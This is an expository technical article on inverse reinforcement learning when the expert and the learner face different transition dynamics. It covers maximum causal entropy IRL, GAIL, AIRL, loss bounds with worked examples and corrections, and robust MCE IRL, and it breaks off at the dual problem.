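# Inverse reinforcement learning when the expert and the learner face different dynamics

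## Inferring rewards from an expert in a different environment

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent wants from recordings of what it does. The agent is called the expert and is often a skilled person. IRL looks for a reward, a number attached to each situation, that would explain the expert's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Engineers use IRL for tasks that people do well but cannot easily score, such as driving. Rawat and Rust's review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the largest published application they know of, in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of the suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

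*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with an autonomous car that has to learn from recordings of a different car. Suppose the recorded car is light and has strong brakes, so its driver brakes late before a bend. A heavier car that brakes at the same point leaves the road. The recordings are still useful, since the heavier car should also stay in its lane and arrive on time. But Viano and colleagues note that almost all IRL algorithms assume the expert's recordings come from the environment in which the learner trains. Under that assumption, late braking looks like part of the goal.

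The dynamics can differ even when the expert and the learner are the same make of machine. The survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists mechanical faults, a draining battery, a change in surface friction and a heavier load among the things that alter how a robot responds to the same command.

### Two environments, one reward

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states $s$, actions $a$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r$, transition dynamics $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that give the probability of each next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the car, the state might hold position and speed, the action is the steering angle and pedal position, and the dynamics depend on factors such as tyre grip and engine power. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives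 the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$, and an optimal policy has the highest possible return.

The expert and the learner each have an MDP. The *expert's dynamics* $T^E$ govern the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, and the *learner's dynamics* $T^L$ govern the one where the learner acts. A *dynamics mismatch* means that $T^E$ and $T^L$ differ while the task, and so the true reward, stays the same. (Many papers write "source" and "target" instead, but they disagree about which is which.) Burnwal and colleagues distinguish "dynamically different" experts, which have the same states and actions as the learner, from "morphologically different" ones, whose states and actions differ as well. A car with worn brakes is dynamically different, while a human hand demonstrating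 for a two-fingered gripper is morphologically different, which is a difference in *embodiment*.

Most of the methods work with a policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a \mid \pi, T)$$

Summing over actions gives the state occupancy $\rho_\pi(s)$. Some papers leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, which only rescales the numbers. The return is a weighted sum of occupancies, so two policies with the same occupancy earn the same return under any reward whatever. Occupancies also obey a conservation law: the time spent in a state must equal the flow into it from the starting distribution and from other states,

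$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} T(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

For fixed dynamics, policies and occupancies correspond one to one, and *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on this fact. The correspondence depends on the dynamics because $T$ appears in the conservation law, so an occupancy that is possible under $T^E$ may be impossible under $T^L$. For example, if the light car enters a bend at a speed from which the heavy car cannot recover, no policy of the heavy car has the light car's occupancy.

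### Why learn a reward, and why recordings do not settle it

The simplest way to use recordings of an expert is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's state-action pairs as one would fit a classifier. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this kind of imitation as learning "how" an expert solves a task, and IRL as learning "why". *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) notes that a cloned policy is tied to its training dynamics, whereas a reward can in principle transfer to a new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of using data from drivers on a closed test track for a car that will drive on city streets.

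Economists have long estimated preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, which taxes new cars heavily and has rarely varied the tax. With no past tax cut to extrapolate from, the economists estimated what car owners value and then computed what those owners would do under other tax rates.

Unfortunately behaviour does not determine the reward. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one can pick any function $\Phi$ of the state and change the reward to

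$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing the optimal policy. This is *potential shaping*. The added terms cancel along any path, apart from a starting term that no action can affect.

Suppose that turning left at a junction leads home, where the reward is 1, and turning right leads to a dead end, where it is 0. Take $\gamma=1$ and let $\Phi$ be the value of each place to a good driver: 1 at the junction, 1 at home and 0 at the dead end. Shaping with this $\Phi$ gives the left turn a reward of $0+1-1=0$ and the right turn $0+0-1=-1$, and the reward at home becomes 0. A good driver turns left under either reward, so recordings from this junction cannot distinguish them. Now suppose the steering is reversed, so that the command "left" takes the car right. Under the original reward, the best command is "right", which takes the car home. The shaped reward,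 stored as a score for each command, is still higher for "left", which takes the car to the dead end.

The problem arises because the shaping term depends on the action. Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the term depends on the next state $s'$ instead, shaping leaves the policy unchanged under all dynamics. The penalty of 1 then applies to reaching the dead end, whichever command led there. But recordings cannot guarantee a reward of that form. When the steering works, nobody records a "left" that ends in the dead end, so no data constrain the reward for that step.

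Rawat and Rust give the extreme case of using the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities as the reward. This reward always explains the expert perfectly, but it contains no information beyond the policy, so it is as useless in a new environment as a clone of the expert. More generally, Villin and colleagues note that recordings from one MDP narrow the reward only to a subspace particular to that MDP. Recordings from a second, sufficiently different environment can remove the ambiguity, but usually only one environment has been recorded.

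### Maximum causal entropy IRL

Maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE IRL), which Brian Ziebart introduced, is the framework behind most of the methods for dynamics mismatch. It has to choose among the many policies consistent with the recordings, and it picks the most random one. In the state-only form that Viano and colleagues use, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_\pi(s) = \rho_E(s)\ \text{ for every state } s$$

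where $\rho_E$ is the expert's state occupancy. The quantity to maximize is the policy's causal entropy, which counts randomness in the agent's choices and leaves out randomness in the environment. An older formula, maximum entropy IRL, does not separate the two. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the consequence with a safe route to a goal and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise costs 100 points. In the older formula good luck is something the agent can buy for a penalty of $\log 2$, so the predicted behaviour is to gamble on the shortcut.

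The reward comes out of the constraints. The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a multiplier $\theta_s$ and add $\sum_s \theta_s\,(\rho_\pi(s) - \rho_E(s))$ to the objective. For fixed multipliers, what remains is a reinforcement learning problem in which state $s$ pays $\theta_s$ and the agent earns a bonus for randomness. So the multipliers act as a reward. The solution is the *soft-optimal* policy, which these equations define:

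$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

Under a soft-optimal policy, better actions are more likely but never certain, which suits human experts because they make mistakes. The algorithm repeatedly computes the soft-optimal policy for the current $\theta$, then raises $\theta_s$ in states where the expert spends more time than the learner and lowers it where the expert spends less. It stops when the occupancies match. When there are too many states to list, the same procedure matches averages of chosen features instead.

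The assumption of a shared environment enters at two points. One is the constraint: the left side depends on $T^L$ and the right side comes from $T^E$, so there may be no policy that satisfies it. The other is less obvious. Gleave and Toyer show that matching occupancies gives the same reward as maximum likelihood, that is, choosing the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Their proof writes the log-probability of each action as $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$ and sums along the recording. Each expected next value then cancels against the value at the following step, but only if the recorded steps follow the same dynamics as the model. Under a mismatch, every step leaves behind

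$$\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{T^L}[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t] - \mathbb{E}_{T^E}[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t]\Big)$$

which depends on the reward and so shifts the answer. The two recipes part company. Maximum likelihood with $T^L$ in the model treats the light car's driver as someone who believed the car was heavy, and must then invent a taste for danger to explain the late braking. Occupancy matching avoids that inference but demands that the heavy car be where the light car was, at the same speeds.

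### Adversarial methods: GAIL and AIRL

MCE IRL solves a full reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward, which is expensive in large environments. Ho and Ermon found a way round this in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). They train a *discriminator*, a classifier $D(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner, and they use its output to reward the learner for producing expert-like pairs. (In their own paper $D$ is high for the learner; the reverse convention is now common.) The objective is

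$$\min_\pi \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy and $\lambda$ its weight. In each round the learner acts in the environment, the discriminator takes one training step on the new data, and the policy takes one small step towards whatever the discriminator rates as expert-like. For a given policy the best possible discriminator is $D^* = \rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. The quantity $\log D^* - \log(1-D^*)$ is therefore the log-ratio of the two occupancies: positive where the learner goes too seldom, negative where it goes too often.

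Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, even with few recordings of the expert. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 percent. However, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert.

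GAIL gives its user a policy and no reward. Once the learner has caught up with the expert, the discriminator can do no better than guess, and $D$ equals one half everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that they could take elsewhere. Their method, AIRL, fixes the form of the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

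The discriminator $D$ takes the policy's probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ as a known value, so only $f$ has to be learned. The learner's reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ then simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is $f$ plus an entropy bonus. When the learner matches the expert and $D$ is one half, $f$ must equal $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. This is the useless reward from Rawat and Rust's extreme case, so in a new environment this version of AIRL is little better than cloning.

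Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms in $h$ have the form of potential shaping and are meant to absorb it, leaving $g$, which depends only on the state, to represent the reward itself. If the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and training reaches its optimum, then $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the expert's value function, each up to a constant.

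The theorem also requires a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them, and every pair of states must be linked. A grid on which every move goes to a neighbouring square fails this condition. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, white squares lead only to black ones and black squares only to white ones, so no white square is linked to a black one. The rewards on white squares can then shift relative to those on black squares without changing behaviour. Adding an action that stays in place makes the grid meet the condition. Fu and colleagues hold that all of their test environments meet it. Gleave and Toyer, who restate the theorem for deterministic dynamics only, could not determine whether standard simulated robot tasks do. The theorem is best read as an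 explanation of why the method can work, and the evidence that it does work has to come from experiments.

Fu and colleagues tested whether rewards learned with AIRL transfer to new dynamics. In small random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL with a state-only $g$ recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal under the new dynamics. The version with a reward on state-action pairs did only slightly better than random there. They also learned a running reward from a simulated four-legged "ant", then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy learned to turn and crawl forward on the hind legs. It scored 130.3, less than half the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's original policy, moved over unchanged, made no progress and scored −58.8.

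### Three environments

In these experiments, the ant's legs changed only after AIRL had finished learning the reward. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three environments. The *demonstration environment* is where the expert's behaviour is recorded, the *interaction environment* is where the learner practises during training, and the *test environment* is where its policy has to work. Standard imitation learning uses the same environment for the first two. When Chae and colleagues trained a version of GAIL this way and varied gravity or mass at test time, performance fell steeply as the change grew.

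| Setting | Demonstration | Interaction | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation, as in GAIL | $T^E$ | $T^E$ | $T^E$ |
| Reward transfer, as in AIRL | $T^E$ | $T^E$ for the reward, then $T^L$ for a new policy | $T^L$ |
| Learning under dynamics mismatch | $T^E$ | $T^L$ | $T^L$, or a variation of it |

Transferring a learned reward to new dynamics is easier than learning a reward from an expert with different dynamics. While AIRL learns the reward, its learner practises in the expert's own environment and can in principle copy the expert exactly. All of the theory above depends on this, since $f$ equals $\log\pi_E$ only when the learner is indistinguishable from the expert. A learner that only ever drives a heavy car cannot exactly copy an expert in a light one. However well it drives, the discriminator may still tell the two apart by their physics, and no theorem then establishes what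 $f$ has converged to. Good results on reward transfer are therefore weak evidence about learning under a mismatch.

The third setting also affects how useful a learned reward is. If the learner trains and is evaluated under $T^L$, a method that outputs only a policy may be enough. A learned reward is useful when the dynamics change again, because the user can train a new policy without going back to the recordings. Papers in this area often compare both kinds of method by the return of the final policy. This is a fair test of the policy, but a high return under $T^L$ does not show that a reward will work under other dynamics.

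### Why the reward should leave actions out

AIRL makes $g$ depend only on the state to remove shaping. There is a simpler reason to do this when the dynamics differ. Viano and colleagues argue that a learner should not recover rewards for particular actions, because the actions that achieve a goal depend on the dynamics. For example, braking forty metres before a bend is right for one car and disastrous for another, but both should be in the lane after it.

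Fu and colleagues state a theorem that a learned reward must depend only on the state if it gives the same optimal policy as a true state-only reward under every possible dynamics. Taken literally, this is too strong, because by Gleave and Toyer's result, a state-only reward plus a shaping term that depends on the next state also keeps its optimal policy under all dynamics. The practical lesson still holds, because a reward on state-action pairs can represent that term only through the action, as in the junction example.

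Restricting rewards to states can lower performance when nothing changes between training and test. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with rewards on state-action pairs and 891.9 with state-only rewards. On the intact ant the scores were 1,238.6 and 1,089.3, and on a swimming robot they were almost the same. Some goals concern actions. For example, a driver may brake gently to save fuel or to spare the passengers, and a state-only reward can express this only if the state includes something like acceleration or fuel level. Dropping actions also doesn't make the expert's states reachable for the learner, so a state-only reward can still favor the heavy car entering the bend at the light car's speed.

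## What ordinary inverse reinforcement learning loses under a mismatch

A state-only reward stops the learner from copying the expert's actions, but MCE IRL still makes it copy the expert's states. Viano and colleagues worked out how much return this can cost. They compare two learners that both act under $T^L$ and both run MCE IRL with state-only rewards. The first learns from an expert who is optimal under $T^L$, so it faces no mismatch, and ends with policy $\pi_1$. The second learns from an expert who is optimal under $T^E$ and ends with policy $\pi_2$. Their theorem limits the difference in return:

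$$\left|V_L^{\pi_1}-V_L^{\pi_2}\right|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;d,\qquad d=\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|T^L(s'\mid s,a)-T^E(s'\mid s,a)\right|$$

$V_L$ is the return under the learner's dynamics and the true reward, and $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in any state. The distance $d$ is measured at the state-action pair where the two environments differ most. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if some action leads to entirely different states in each.

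### Where the bound comes from

With a state-only reward, a policy's return is a weighted sum of its state occupancies. Policy $\pi_1$ has the same occupancy as the best policy under $T^L$, so its return is the best possible there, $V^*_L$. Policy $\pi_2$ has the expert's occupancy, so its return equals the expert's return in the expert's own environment, $V^*_E$. The loss is therefore $V^*_L-V^*_E$, the gap between the best returns available in the two environments.

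Viano and colleagues take a limit on that gap from an existing theorem, and the argument is short. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two optimal values of any state. One step of the Bellman equation gives

$$\delta\ \le\ \gamma\,\delta+\gamma\,d\,\frac{|R|^{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term is the difference in the next state's value. The second arises because the environments send the agent to different next states, whose values are at most $|R|^{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value. Solving for $\delta$ gives the bound.

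The argument also implies, though the paper does not state this, that no policy can match the expert if the expert's environment allows a higher return than the learner's. A matching policy would earn $V^*_E$ under $T^L$, but no policy can earn more than $V^*_L$ there. The theorem assumes that a matching policy exists, so it does not cover such cases.

If the learner first builds a simulator of the expert's environment and then matches the expert inside it, Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide how accurate the simulator must be. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound guarantees a loss below 1 only if $d$ is at most about 0.011.

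*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the bound with total variation distance, which is half of $d$, so the bound gains a factor of 2. It also argues that having few recordings has a similar effect to a mismatch. If an action fails 10 percent of the time but failed in three of ten recorded attempts, the recordings fit an environment where it fails 30 percent of the time. The learner then faces a mismatch with that environment, even though the expert acted in the learner's own.

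The bound assumes that the expert is exactly optimal. For a soft-optimal expert, Viano and colleagues prove a much weaker bound, with an additional term that grows with $\sqrt{d}$ and with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$.

### The three-state example

Viano and colleagues illustrate the loss with an environment of three states. The agent starts in $s_0$, where the reward is 0, and chooses between two actions. It then stays forever in either a good state $s_1$, where the reward is 1 at every step, or a bad state $s_2$, where the reward is −1 at every step. Action $a_2$ always leads to $s_2$. Action $a_1$ always leads to $s_1$ in the learner's environment, but in the expert's environment it leads to $s_2$ instead with probability $\varepsilon$.

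The expert always chooses $a_1$, since slipping sometimes is better than going to the bad state every time. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, its occupancy is 0.1 in $s_0$, 0.81 in $s_1$ and 0.09 in $s_2$. A learner that always chose $a_1$ would have occupancies of 0.1, 0.9 and 0. To match the expert's occupancy, the learner must choose $a_1$ with probability 0.9 and deliberately go to the bad state the rest of the time.

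The good state is worth 9, because $0.9+0.9^2+\dots=9$. The matching learner earns $9\times(0.9-0.1)=7.2$, while a learner without a mismatch would earn 9, so the loss is 1.8. Since $d=2\varepsilon=0.2$, this equals $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$. The general bound on the loss is 18, ten times as large.

The learned reward is also distorted. For a soft-optimal learner to choose $a_1$ nine times out of ten, the reward of $s_1$ must exceed that of $s_2$ by $(\ln 9)/9\approx 0.24$, whereas the true difference is 2. The learned reward still ranks the two states correctly, so a new policy that maximized it would always choose $a_1$ and lose nothing. With more slipping, the ranking becomes wrong too. At $\varepsilon=0.6$ the expert still does best with $a_1$, but it ends up in the bad state 60 percent of the time. A matching learner therefore chooses $a_1$ only 40 percent of the time, infers that $s_2$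 is the better state, and earns −1.8.

Behavioural cloning would get this example right, because the best action happens to be the same in both environments.

### In what sense the bound is tight

Viano and colleagues call their bound tight and offer the three-state example as proof. The example shows that the loss can grow in direct proportion to $d$. But the loss in the example contains only the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, because the expert can slip only on its first move and errors cannot accumulate. The example therefore does not show that the bound needs the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

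Results on a closely related question settle the matter. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration, limits how much the value of one fixed policy can differ between two environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact worst case. They track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-d/2$ of the overlap, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-d/2)^t$ remains. The usual proof, by contrast, adds a fresh error at every step and eventually counts more than the whole probability. Rescaled to rewards between $-|R|^{\max}$ and $|R|^{\max}$, their limit is

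$$2\,|R|^{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d/2)}\right)$$

The bound also applies to the gap between the two environments' optimal values, because one can run the better environment's best policy in the other. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $d=0.2$, the bound is 9.47 instead of 18.

In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the agent can slip at every step. A small addition turns this into an IRL problem. The agent starts in the good state. In the expert's environment, each $a_1$ carries a 10 percent risk of falling into the bad state forever. In the learner's environment, $a_1$ always keeps the agent in the good state and $a_2$ leads to the bad state. To match the expert, the learner must choose $a_2$ with probability 0.1 at every step, and so loses 9.47, the full amount. If the risk is only 0.1 percent, it loses 0.178, and the bound of Viano and colleagues gives 0.18. Their bound, including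 the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, is thus tight for very small mismatches, though their own example does not establish this.

The bound quickly becomes uninformative as the mismatch grows. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, no two policies can differ in return by more than 20, and the bound exceeds 20 once $d$ exceeds 0.22. At $\gamma=0.99$, which Viano and colleagues used in their grid experiments, the bound becomes uninformative at $d=0.02$. The smallest mismatch in those experiments was about 0.1, so the bound does not constrain any of their results. The version for soft-optimal experts is even less informative, since its extra term alone is about 1,100 in the three-state example.

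*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to change the learner's objective instead of looking for a sharper analysis. The same reasoning applies to IRL, because a learner that matches states exactly can suffer the worst-case loss, and a better proof cannot rule that out.

### A good return does not mean a correct reward

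The bound applies to the return of the learner's policy, but the learned reward can be much further off. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study an algorithm that is given the expert's policy and searches for a reward that would explain it, but assumes slightly wrong dynamics. They compare rewards using a distance from 0 to 1 that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They prove that no error in the dynamics is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned and true rewards, and they describe a distance of 0.5 as very large. The theorem covers both optimal and soft-optimal experts.

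The problem comes from rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ but slips to $s_2$ 10 percent of the time, and the reward includes $+k$ for landing in $s_1$ and $-9k$ for landing in $s_2$. These terms cancel on average, so they don't affect the expert's behavior, and $k$ can't be inferred from the demonstrations. If the learner's slip rate is 11 percent, the same terms average $-0.1k$, and $k$ can be arbitrarily large.

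This is a worst case over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting which rewards the algorithm may consider could avoid it, provided the true reward is still allowed. One such restriction is to allow only rewards that depend on the state and not on the action that led to it.

### When no policy can match the expert

In the reverse of the three-state example, the learner's $a_1$ slips 10 percent of the time and the expert's never does. The expert's occupancy is 0.1 in $s_0$, 0.9 in $s_1$ and 0 in $s_2$. The learner cannot reproduce this, because even if it always chooses $a_1$ it spends only 0.81 of its time in $s_1$. Comparing best returns leads to the same conclusion, since the expert earns 9 and the learner can earn at most 7.2.

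Viano and colleagues give a general test for whether a matching policy exists. They fix the target occupancy $\rho_E$ and treat the learner's action probabilities as unknowns. Each state then contributes two linear equations:

$$\rho_E(s)-(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)=\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho_E(s')\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,T^L(s\mid s',a'),\qquad \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=1$$

The conservation law for occupancies and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 are both linear equations. Linear equations have a solution exactly when adding the column of known values to the coefficient matrix does not raise its rank, the number of independent rows. The paper proves that a matching policy exists if and only if this condition holds.

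The paper does not apply the test to the reversed example, but the calculation takes one line. The equations for $s_0$ have the solution

$$\pi(a_1)=\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\approx 1.11,\qquad \pi(a_2)=-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\approx -0.11$$

The ranks agree, so the condition holds, but no matching policy exists because matching would require a negative weight on $a_2$ to cancel the slips, and a probability cannot be negative. Viano and colleagues require non-negative probabilities when they define a policy, but the proof in their appendix never uses that requirement. The rank condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

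The algebra behind the test contains two further errors. First, the matrix in the main text lacks the factor $\gamma$ that appears in the appendix equation. Without it the equations never have a solution, because adding up the conservation equations gives $\gamma=1$. Second, even with $\gamma$ restored, one equation is always redundant, because the sum of the conservation equations already follows from the other equations. The matrix therefore never has full rank, so the paper's corollary, which gives full rank as a sufficient condition, never applies.

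To correct the test, one looks for non-negative numbers $x(s,a)$ that obey the conservation law under $T^L$ and satisfy $\sum_a x(s,a)=\rho_E(s)$. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly when the states can be listed. The correction also matters for the robust method of Viano and colleagues, because their argument that it has a solution relies on the theorem.

Their appendix also gives a bound for the case where no policy matches. For ordinary MCE IRL, this bound is twice the original plus a term proportional to the distance between the learner's policy and the expert's. The theorem doesn't limit that distance, so a small mismatch no longer guarantees a small loss.

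### Copying accidents and chasing the unreachable

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fails for different reasons in the two versions of the example. In the original, the learner can match the expert's state occupancies, but it does so by deliberately visiting states that the expert reached through bad luck. State occupancies show where the expert went, but not whether it meant to go there. In the reversed version, the learner tries to match occupancies that it cannot achieve.

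Trying to match the expert does no harm in the reversed example. After every round the learner still spends too little time in $s_1$ and too much in $s_2$, so the algorithm keeps raising the reward of $s_1$ and lowering that of $s_2$. The rewards never converge, but the policy moves towards always choosing $a_1$, which is the best the learner can do.

Add a safe alternative and the pursuit becomes costly. Let $a_2$ now lead to a safe state with reward 0, and let the bad state pay −2. The expert's $a_1$ always reaches the good state. The learner's reaches it only half the time and otherwise ends in the bad state, so the learner should choose the safe state. But the expert never visited either the safe state or the bad one, and the recordings contain nothing to show which is worse. If the learner chooses $a_1$ with probability $p$, each update changes the rewards in these proportions:

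| State | Expert's share after the choice | Learner's share | Change in learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | $p/2$ | $+(1-p/2)$ |
| Bad | 0 | $p/2$ | $-p/2$ |
| Safe | 0 | $1-p$ | $-(1-p)$ |

The appeal of $a_1$ is the average of the good and bad rewards minus the safe reward. Each update raises it by $\tfrac{3}{2}(1-p)$, which is positive until the learner always gambles. The final policy earns $9\times(-0.5)=-4.5$, when it could have earned 0.

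The grid experiments of Viano and colleagues fit both patterns. The agent moves one cell at a time, and with some probability, the noise level, the environment ignores its action and sends it to a random cell. The expert's noise ranged from 0 to 0.2 and the learner's from 0 to 0.1. When the expert's environment was noisier than the learner's, the learner had random jumps to copy, and the return of ordinary MCE IRL fell roughly in a straight line as the difference grew. When the expert's environment was less noisy, performance generally stayed good. The learner could not match so precise an expert, but trying to did little harm, as in the reversed example. However, random noise that affects every action equally is a mild mismatch because it rarely changes which action is best, so these results do not show that unreachable targets are harmless in general.

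In continuous control, the learner may be unable to reproduce even a single step of the expert's. Burnwal and colleagues point out that methods which match pairs of consecutive states assume that the learner can make the same moves as the expert, which different dynamics do not guarantee. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) explains that in adversarial training, a powerful discriminator can then distinguish the learner from the expert perfectly, so its output gives the learner no useful guidance. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, also report that the existing imitation methods they tested performed worse when the expert's and learner's dynamics differed.

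## Guarding against the worst dynamics in a set

In the three-state example, ordinary MCE IRL copies the expert's slips because its model can only explain them as deliberate. If the learner knew $T^E$, it could avoid this by running IRL in a simulator of the expert's environment, where slips happen by accident, and then training a new policy on the learned reward under $T^L$. But the learner usually does not know $T^E$, and Viano and colleagues point out that guessing it helps little. Any guess that allows a matching policy yields a reward that explains the recordings, so the learner cannot tell from them which guess was closest.

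The robust MCE IRL algorithm assumes only that $T^E$ lies in a set of dynamics around $T^L$. It searches for a policy that matches the expert under the worst dynamics in that set.

### The uncertainty set

Robust reinforcement learning deals with agents that know their environment only roughly. The designer chooses an *uncertainty set*, the collection of dynamics the agent should be ready for, and the agent maximizes its return under the worst dynamics in that set. Many uncertainty sets are rectangular. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in a rectangular set, each state-action pair has its own set of possible outcomes, independent of the others, and the full set contains every combination. For example, a car's brakes could be weak in one bend and strong in the next.

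Rectangularity assumes that the dynamics can vary independently at each state-action pair. Real cars don't behave that way, but the assumption lets an algorithm find the worst outcome for one pair at a time. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, restate the standard result that the worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation with a unique solution, and that repeated updates converge to it. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

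Viano and colleagues use the set

$$\mathcal{T}_\alpha=\big\{\,\alpha T^L+(1-\alpha)\bar T\;:\;\bar T\ \text{any transition dynamics}\,\big\}$$

In one type of set, the learner's own dynamics apply at every step with probability $\alpha$, and with probability $1-\alpha$ the next state may follow any distribution. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) lists this type, called R-contamination, among those whose worst case takes little computation to find.

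Viano and colleagues describe $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ as the set of all dynamics within a distance $2(1-\alpha)$ of $T^L$, using the distance $d$ from their bound. Every member lies within that distance, but the set contains all such dynamics only if $T^L$ is deterministic. Every member keeps at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability that $T^L$ gives to each outcome, so mixing can add outcomes but cannot remove them. Suppose an action slips 10 percent of the time for the learner and never for the expert. The distance is only 0.2, yet no $\alpha$ above 0 brings $T^E$ into the set. So the set can cover an expert whose environment adds accidents to the learner's, but not one whose environment rules out an accident that the learner can have.

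Guarding against the whole set also has an odd effect, which the paper does not discuss. The worst $\bar T$ sends the agent from wherever it is to the least valuable state anywhere. The soft Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp\!\Big(r(s)+\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T^L}[V(s')\mid s,a]\Big)+\gamma(1-\alpha)\min_{x}V(x)$$

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. The agent behaves exactly as if its discount factor were $\alpha\gamma$, which makes it more short-sighted but no more careful. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.9$, its horizon shrinks from about 100 steps to about 9.

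### Replacing the dynamics with an opponent

Robust MCE IRL keeps the objective and the constraint of the ordinary problem and adds a minimization over the set:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{T\in\mathcal{T}_\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_\pi^{T}(s)=\rho_E(s)\ \text{for every state } s$$

where $\rho_\pi^T$ is the state occupancy of $\pi$ under $T$. Multipliers on the constraints again serve as rewards, and the dual problem is

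$$\min_\theta\ \max_\pi\ \min_{T\in\mathcal{T}_\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]+\sum_s\theta_s\big(\rho_\pi^{T}(s)-\rho_E(s)\big)$$

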